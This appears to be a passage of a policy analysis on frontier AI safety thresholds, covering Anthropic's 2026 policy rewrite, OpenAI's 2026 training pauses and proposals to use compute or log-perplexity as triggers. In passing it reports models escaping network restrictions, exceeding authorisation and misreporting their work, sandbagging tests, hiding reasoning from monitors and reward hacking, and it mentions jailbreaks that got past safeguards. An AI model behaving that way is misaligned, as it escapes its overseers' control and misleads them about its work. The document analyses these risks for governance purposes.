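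The AI research decisions suggest that the burden of safeguards also affects how companies respond to ambiguous results. When Anthropic's quick tests could no longer show that Opus 4 was below the biology threshold, the company applied the next level of safeguards. When its tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold, it relied on the staff survey and did not apply the next level. Anthropic may have had good reason to think danger was less likely in the second case. But it had found the ASL-3 safeguards manageable and doubted that it could carry out some of the higher-level ones alone, which gave it a strong reason to interpret an unclear result as reassuring.

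## Do commitments hold when the test result can be disputed?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had found that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to slow down or stop, even if no other company did. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company badly and do the public little good. He doesn't think, though, that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

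His account is a problem for people who hope that a firm consequence can make up for a weak test. They argue that a rough test that can stop a release is worth more than an excellent one that everybody is free to ignore, which makes sense when the result is clear. But when people can dispute the result, the more the consequence would cost the company, the more reason it has to decide that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

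Suppose a company would lose 100 units by pausing and 200 if it were caught misreading a result in its own favour. If it has published a cut score, outsiders might have a 90 percent chance of catching a misreading. The expected penalty is 180, so the company does better by reading the result honestly. If the threshold is "significant" help, the chance of getting caught might be only 20 percent. The expected penalty falls to 40, and the company does better by misreading the result. But if reaching the threshold required only safeguards that cost 10, instead of a pause, the company would do better by being honest even with the vague wording.

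Few people would make this calculation consciously, and they needn't be dishonest, because several readings of the test result are defensible and they have a strong reason to prefer one.

That preference can make even a good test unreliable. In the earlier worked example, a clean result from the test that caught 90 percent of dangerous models lowered the chance of danger from 5 percent to 0.65 percent, below the 2 percent line for applying safeguards. If staff explain away half of the flags and can't tell which are false, a cleared model has about a 3.1 percent chance of being dangerous, so the developer should keep the safeguards on. Explaining away about a quarter of the flags is enough to raise the chance to roughly 2 percent.

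### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the main source of this pressure. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause development or deployment, alone if necessary, when a model reached a threshold and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky, who led the redesign, calls dropping this implied commitment the biggest change. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

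Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards. It also kept a list of which capabilities call for which protections, but now presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry. A separate list covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals, and grades its own progress on them. One goal is to find a way of attacking its own systems that works better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Another is to keep central records of its most important development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic says these goals aren't hard commitments.

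Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports assess the overall risk from its models, including those it uses only internally, and describe where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to discuss how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it did to alert the public.

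Karnofsky's main reason for the change is that Anthropic couldn't have met the old requirements. People generally understood the higher levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those levels within two years. He saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models almost as severely. He also thinks a lone pause would have encouraged some competitors and made Anthropic look alarmist, because its evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade anyone else.

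He has an obvious interest in describing the old policy as broken. Still, an employee gains little by admitting that his company's risk assessments were under pressure, so that part of his account is more credible. The remedy also fits the problem, since staff have less to fear from reporting a high risk if the finding doesn't force a pause, though this means that such a finding doesn't stop anything by itself.

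### When a forcing function works

Karnofsky credits the earlier policy with one partial success, making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). He believes the company would not have achieved this for weapons-related requests without something like the policy. Largely because of the policy, researchers prioritized classifiers that block such requests, but much of the work was coordination. Staff in different departments had to build the classifiers into products, keep them cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used them too. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by leadership gave them a reason to help.

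Publishing a report on the safeguards in May 2025 had a similar effect. When someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next version.

Karnofsky is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But staff disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access. He also worries that the focus on weights took effort away from ordinary security improvements.

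Preparation for the next level never became as urgent. The targets were so far out of reach that staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. The policy also didn't lead to laws that require specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. He thinks the old policy was effective mostly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders publicly supported a goal, and much less because of the threat of having to stop training.

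The ASL-3 safeguards can't show whether Karnofsky is right about this, because Anthropic had both a public goal and a threatened delay at the time. The Roadmap will be a better test because it keeps the public goal without the threatened delay. He considers the Roadmap's strength an open question.

Another problem with achievable targets is that they depend on a company's staff and budget, while the safeguards it needs depend on how dangerous its models are. A company could therefore meet every goal on its roadmap and still be taking an unacceptable risk. Karnofsky agrees that voluntary policies can't make the risk very low by themselves.

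### The people who relied on the promise

Some readers of Karnofsky's post had taken the old policy as a firm promise. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and cited an earlier exchange with the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger replied that he had been describing the policy as it stood at the time, and that it had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

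In Anthropic's defence, its policy allowed revisions, and METR's original 2023 proposal included an escape clause for developers whose competitors rushed ahead. But METR wanted any developer that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy without saying this, and Karnofsky doesn't think the catastrophic risk from today's systems is high. The critics therefore got neither the promised pause nor the public warning that METR had proposed in its place.

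It isn't clear how much harm this did. The same commenter thinks people in AI safety made bad strategic decisions because they believed Anthropic would secure its weights against foreign states. Another commenter, who had discussed that level of security with funders and policy researchers, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy.

Commenters also disputed the policy's main success. One estimated that anyone could get past the safeguards on essentially any model in about ten hours. Others replied that a well-known example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's strictest protections didn't cover at the time. The researchers behind the example agreed, but said they had later found a way past the biological safeguards too. That took about 40 hours, and the flaw was fixed after they reported it. So a company and its critics can agree that a model has reached a threshold but disagree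 about whether the required safeguards work.

To protect people who rely on a threshold, a company could judge each model by the thresholds that were in force when it started developing the model, even if it had since relaxed them. It would then gain nothing for that model by relaxing a threshold just before the model reached it. But it would also have to follow thresholds that had turned out to be mistakes. A milder rule would be to publish each model's assessment under both the old and the new policy, but act on the new one. Readers could then see which releases depended on the revision.

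Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Opus 4 and OpenAI's controls on Astra both followed from if-then commitments. So one commenter's conclusion that such commitments are dead, and that campaigners should seek rules that apply immediately, goes too far.

### Did nine companies move their thresholds?

A photo caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, from September 2026, describes a much wider retreat. It says nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. The caption cites no source, and the available evidence doesn't support it.

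The same two numbers appear in METR's December 2025 survey, but there they count published policies that contain thresholds, not companies that had moved their thresholds. The best evidence of a retreat is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which reports that four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger limits. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The caption may have combined the two findings, but nothing confirms this.

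The Institute isn't a neutral observer. Its chair accused AI companies of "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But Anthropic's own announcement confirms the Institute's finding about the company.

A company can also weaken a pledge to pause without moving the threshold, by changing what happens when a model reaches it, as Anthropic did. Or it can decide that the threshold doesn't apply. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent on MASK, a test of honesty, which was over the company's own limit. Although the limit was precise, xAI could still dispute which models it covered, and said it didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

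GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that some policies also let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protections. The rationale is that one more such model adds little risk. So if one company reads an ambiguous test result too favourably and releases a model with weak safeguards, its release can allow others to do the same.

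### Why OpenAI held models back in 2026

OpenAI held back its models several times in 2026. The August slowdown may have been the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk, according to a description cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

| What OpenAI held back | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
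| Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Mainly the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Astra work that didn't meet new security rules | Until each workload met them | Astra's possible Critical rating for cyberattacks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | New safety requirements, after both of these events |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training got around network restrictions on September 20 |
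| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI never released it | The model's behaviour fell short of OpenAI's standards |

A capability threshold clearly led to the pause in Astra work. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Once OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be at that level, it required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools.

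The other decisions mostly followed incidents or judgments about how a model behaved. The September halt came after a model exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November account of its safety practices, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. A threshold for dangerous capabilities wouldn't have caught Astra's problem, which was how the model tended to behave rather than what it was able to do.

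The causes are hard to separate completely. OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That month, OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores, which is an advantage in a trigger. Once OpenAI knew that a model had reached the internet against its rules, nobody had to decide whether the model's help was "meaningful". But an incident can trigger a response only after something has gone wrong.

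OpenAI deserves some credit for using its discretion to pause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it acted without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. But outsiders can see only the pauses OpenAI announced, not the times it considered pausing and carried on. The company was also under unusual scrutiny. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the GPT-6.1 decision within a wider industry push to slow down. OpenAI might use its discretion differently under less scrutiny.

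Anthropic's position shifted during the same period. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and, InfoCom reports, described the decision as independent of any security incident. The delay also looks discretionary, since Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases by late November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

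OpenAI has since tried to make its decisions more systematic. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". In November it said that such requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence.

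A safety case can change what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. Under a capability threshold, a company may continue unless it finds that a model is dangerous. If it must first make a convincing safety case, an ambiguous result counts against continuing. But somebody still has to decide whether the case is convincing, and a company that judges its own safety cases will feel the same pressure that Karnofsky described.

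### Who should decide, and by what rules

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to end its leaders' power to override the group. It also notes that the companies have called for a coordinated pause without saying who would decide when to start or end one.

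OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement would be a good one to let outsiders decide whether a model has reached. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the High level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises the company for admitting this, but thinks its tests are good enough only when combined with experience using the model internally, which outsiders mostly lack. The next level, Critical, would require safeguards during development and could slow OpenAI's own research. An independent decision will be more valuable then because the company will have more reason to find that a model falls short of the threshold.

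Outside evaluators may soon know enough to judge a disputed test result. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Evaluators with this access could watch staff use a model instead of relying on a survey of them, but the access doesn't give them the power to settle the dispute.

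When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it required outside review of its Risk Reports only at a very high capability level, though it was already running trials of such review. Karnofsky explains that the company would struggle to answer an unfair reviewer in public because the details are sensitive. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, since many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the organisations that might do the reviews. He doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on a particular company's practices, though a law could require them to.

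Having an outside body judge the results doesn't make the tests any better. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. An outside body would need a rule for handling such mixed evidence. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, the rule should be to keep the safeguards on.

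Registering cut scores in advance would leave less to argue about. Before testing a model, a company would tell an outside body which tests count, which scores trigger action and how it will treat refusals. The treatment of refusals decided one of Astra's biology results. Given xAI's decision about its coding model, companies should also specify which models the rule covers. They would still need a way to replace a faulty test, and the outside body could approve replacements before anyone sees the new model's results.

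Publishing the reasons for every change is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic did so at length in February. Its critics could respond to those reasons, but they couldn't stop the change. Model Republic argues that Anthropic's rewrite reveals a problem that current laws can't address. SB 53 penalises a company for violating its own framework, but a company can avoid a violation by rewriting the framework first.

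A company could also reduce the pressure on its assessors by making the consequences of crossing a threshold more gradual. The decisions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 suggested that a company more readily treats a model as over a threshold when the consequences are manageable. OpenAI's High rating of GPT-6.2 Astra for self-improvement fits this, since it meant stronger safeguards and not a pause, though a few decisions can't prove much. A policy could start with extra monitoring, then limit internal use of the model, and require a pause only if the evidence of danger grew stronger. The pause would still be very expensive, so a company should be most willing to hand that decision to someone else.

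## Would a precise measure with no known link to harm make a better trigger?

A company under pressure has less room to misread a result if the trigger is something it can measure precisely. Legislators already use one such quantity, the amount of computing used to train a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another, how accurately a model predicts text. Measuring either one is much easier than showing that anything dangerous happens at a particular value.

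### Counting training compute

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computing. The threshold therefore mostly determines which developers have to look for danger, and it doesn't prohibit any model.

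Compute is reasonably good for this purpose. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total compute before a run starts. But compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations will take an eighth as many after three years, and the presumption will no longer apply to it.

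California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already have this problem. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less computing than that, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report by IT之家. If California counts operations the same way, most of this leading developer's new models were below the threshold.

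Models can also improve without more training. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better with more computing power for those steps. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to better intuition and extra computing at run time to more methodical thinking. A threshold based on training compute counts only the extra training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were relying largely on the assumption that bigger training runs lead to more advanced capabilities, just as major companies were turning to alternatives.

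### What log-perplexity measures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. It applies to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, train the model to use what it has learned for tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems.

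Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting text that it didn't see in training. The formula is

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the next three tokens in a computer program are "return", "total" and a semicolon, and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent. The natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22. They add up to −2.30, so the log-perplexity is 2.30 / 3, or about 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

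Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on part of its internal codebase. The second column of the table converts each score into a probability. A model would earn that score if it assigned that probability to every correct token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
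| About 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| About 0.76 | 47 percent | A model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | Further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

His proposal is an if-then commitment with a numerical trigger. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers could move on to the next limit.

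On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea in a company statement. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and said that perplexity and other evaluations together were the most promising basis for shared standards. It said the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

Much of the proposal is still unspecified. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no value or date for the first limit. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is only his forecast of where new capabilities will appear. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

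### Why a developer might want this number

Log-perplexity would leave staff little to argue about. Two runs of the same model on the same file should give almost the same score, and nobody has to decide whether the model's help is "significant". That would remove some of the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, at least over whether a model had reached the threshold.

A company can also calculate the number early, when pretraining ends, before it has trained the model to do particular tasks and before anyone knows which dangers to test for. Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the capabilities that will appear next. Tests of weapons knowledge can't detect a capability nobody has thought of, but a sharp drop in log-perplexity might at least be a sign that something is about to change. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees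 that the measure can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Log-perplexity also has an advantage over compute. If a company trains an equally good model with half the compute, its compute total falls but the model's log-perplexity stays the same. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity for this reason, though he doubts that it is exactly the right metric. Much of AI's speedup of AI research appears to come from efficiency gains.

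This matters because Pachocki worries about the speed of progress as much as about any particular capability. He saw OpenAI's models go quickly from being unable to solve open mathematics problems to solving one after another. He thinks a similar jump in pretraining research is possible as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably couldn't keep up. If developers want to slow that process, it makes sense to set a limit on a measure of pretraining progress. They could do so without knowing which score makes a model dangerous. Because the limit would be visible, rivals could also coordinate around it, even if its exact level were a matter of choice.

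### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI's own data provide a good test of whether log-perplexity tracks capability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same log-perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. A company that tracked only log-perplexity would have seen little change during one of the fastest periods of progress.

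IT之家 gives figures from Kaplan's reply that make the same point. The index here is a version of Epoch's that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. This is a serious problem because a trigger has to rank models correctly near the limit. The same thing happened with three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which had almost identical scores even though they rose from 130 to 140 on the index.

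Pachocki lists this weakness himself. Reasoning in steps makes a model much more capable but doesn't lower its log-perplexity. He might reply that a limit should apply to what a model could do after further training, and that GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had trained it to reason in the same way. That is plausible, and a reason to keep tracking log-perplexity. But a limit on pretraining would still have allowed everything that OpenAI achieved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

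The flat stretch may be partly due to a change in OpenAI's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for it. If the new tokeniser cuts code into fewer and longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the later models' progress. The change wouldn't explain the differences among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all came after it.

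A limit on pretraining would also give developers an incentive to improve their models through reinforcement learning instead, in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He points out that Anthropic's larger recent models do better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is fairly weak evidence that pretraining is safer, since models have also become better at noticing tests, as Kaplan acknowledges.

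### Comparing one company's score with another's

A common limit requires scores that are comparable across companies. At present they mostly aren't, because companies measure log-perplexity on different text and with different tokenisers. Lambert explains in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower the score just by changing the size of the model's vocabulary.

The effect can be large. In the three-token example, the model gave the line of code a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 10 percent. Suppose another tokeniser splits "total" in two, giving the line four tokens, and the model still gives the line a probability of 10 percent. The log-perplexity falls from 2.30 / 3, or 0.77, to 2.30 / 4, or 0.58. That drop would take the model past the entire range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities, even though it predicts the code no better than before.

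Microsoft has shown that companies can get around this. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation data, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI and had permission to use the data. Mowshowitz reports that Suleyman called this access a special case. For wider comparisons, Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which divides a model's total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both tokenisers in the example would then give the same score.

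Companies would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI uses its own code, which its models may predict better than a competitor's would. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do in general, because of what they were trained on. If companies shared the test text, a developer could also lower its score by training on it, or raise its score by leaving similar material out of the training data. An outside body could reduce this problem by keeping the text secret and running the measurements itself.

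Even a perfectly fair comparison measures prediction, and a model can do worse on one measure of prediction and better on another. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident they are. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80 percent. Another answers 85 percent of the same questions correctly but is always 99 percent sure. The first has a log-perplexity of about 0.50 and the second about 0.70. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores much worse.

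### Which score is dangerous?

Nobody knows which capabilities will appear at a given score. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular capabilities would appear at the scores where they did. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the graph. The pattern in OpenAI's table is also only a correlation. Many other things about its models improved at the same time, so the drop to 0.76 may not have enabled the mathematical results.

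The link to harm is even weaker for a specific danger such as biological weapons. Suppose a developer trains two models that both score 0.72 on code, but removes most virology papers from the training data of one of them. The models might differ greatly in how much they could help a novice make a virus, despite having the same score.

Small changes are hard to interpret, too. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same fall removes less than a quarter. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. This is the problem of unequal steps that Lewis described.

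Log-perplexity might be a relevant measure for one danger. A model with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally, without writing it where a monitor could read it. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. He still thinks developers can catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, if they strengthen separate monitoring models as the main models grow.

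Researchers could check this link by prompting models with different scores to misbehave in harmless ways and counting how often monitors noticed. If monitors caught 95 percent of the attempts by models at 0.90 and 90 percent at 0.80, but only 60 percent at 0.75, a limit a little below 0.80 would have a rationale much like the one for a drink-driving limit. OpenAI hasn't published such results with its proposal, though they would do more to justify a limit than a more precise score would.

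### Anthropic's alternative

When Pachocki's post appeared, Anthropic had already said it preferred capability evaluations, but Mowshowitz complained that it hadn't named a concrete alternative metric. Kaplan's reply on December 4 was more specific. It included Anthropic's own log-perplexity curve, although he thinks log-perplexity alone is an inadequate limit. According to IT之家, he would combine tests of finished models, such as Epoch's index, with measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also have auditors work inside companies and make developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

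A few days earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed related principles for legislation, including outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

Anthropic's measures are closer to the actual dangers, but most of them have the problems that made a simple number attractive. A capability index depends on which benchmarks go into it, and a model can deliberately do badly on them. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without it. A company that had to pause at an index score of 175 would have a reason to dispute how the index is calculated. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete, so each may prefer the measure that suits its own way of building models.

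AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to use both kinds of measure. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety work, with outside auditors checking the allocation, and the government would adjust the minimum according to measured capabilities. Compliance would then be easy to check, while the harder-to-interpret evidence about capabilities would determine how strict the rule is.

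### What to attach to a precise number

How much a weak link to harm matters depends on what response the threshold triggers. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 50 units, and either extra monitoring or a long pause would prevent it. If the monitoring itself causes a loss of 0.1 units, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.2 percent. If the pause causes a loss of 20 units, the chance has to be above 40 percent. A drop in log-perplexity could easily justify the monitoring, but justifying the pause would take much more evidence.

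Precise measures are therefore most useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely. A developer could promise to bring in outside evaluators whenever log-perplexity had fallen by 0.02, or a capability index had risen by 5 points, since the last model they examined. If that model was GPT-4o, the log-perplexity rule would have triggered a review of GPT-4.5 but not of o1 or o3, while the index rule would have triggered a review of all three. For a future model with new abilities that no benchmark covers, log-perplexity might be the only one of the two measures to trigger a review.

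Neither number should be enough to clear a model. GPT-5.2's score was close to GPT-4's, and a company that skipped new tests for that reason would have missed nearly three years of progress.

Pachocki's proposal would also require a difficult judgment about when development could resume. Developers could cross the limit once they were able to monitor their models well enough, so somebody would have to test the monitoring. That test would need validation too, and a company waiting to resume would have a strong incentive to interpret the result generously. Measuring log-perplexity precisely at the limit would not solve either problem.
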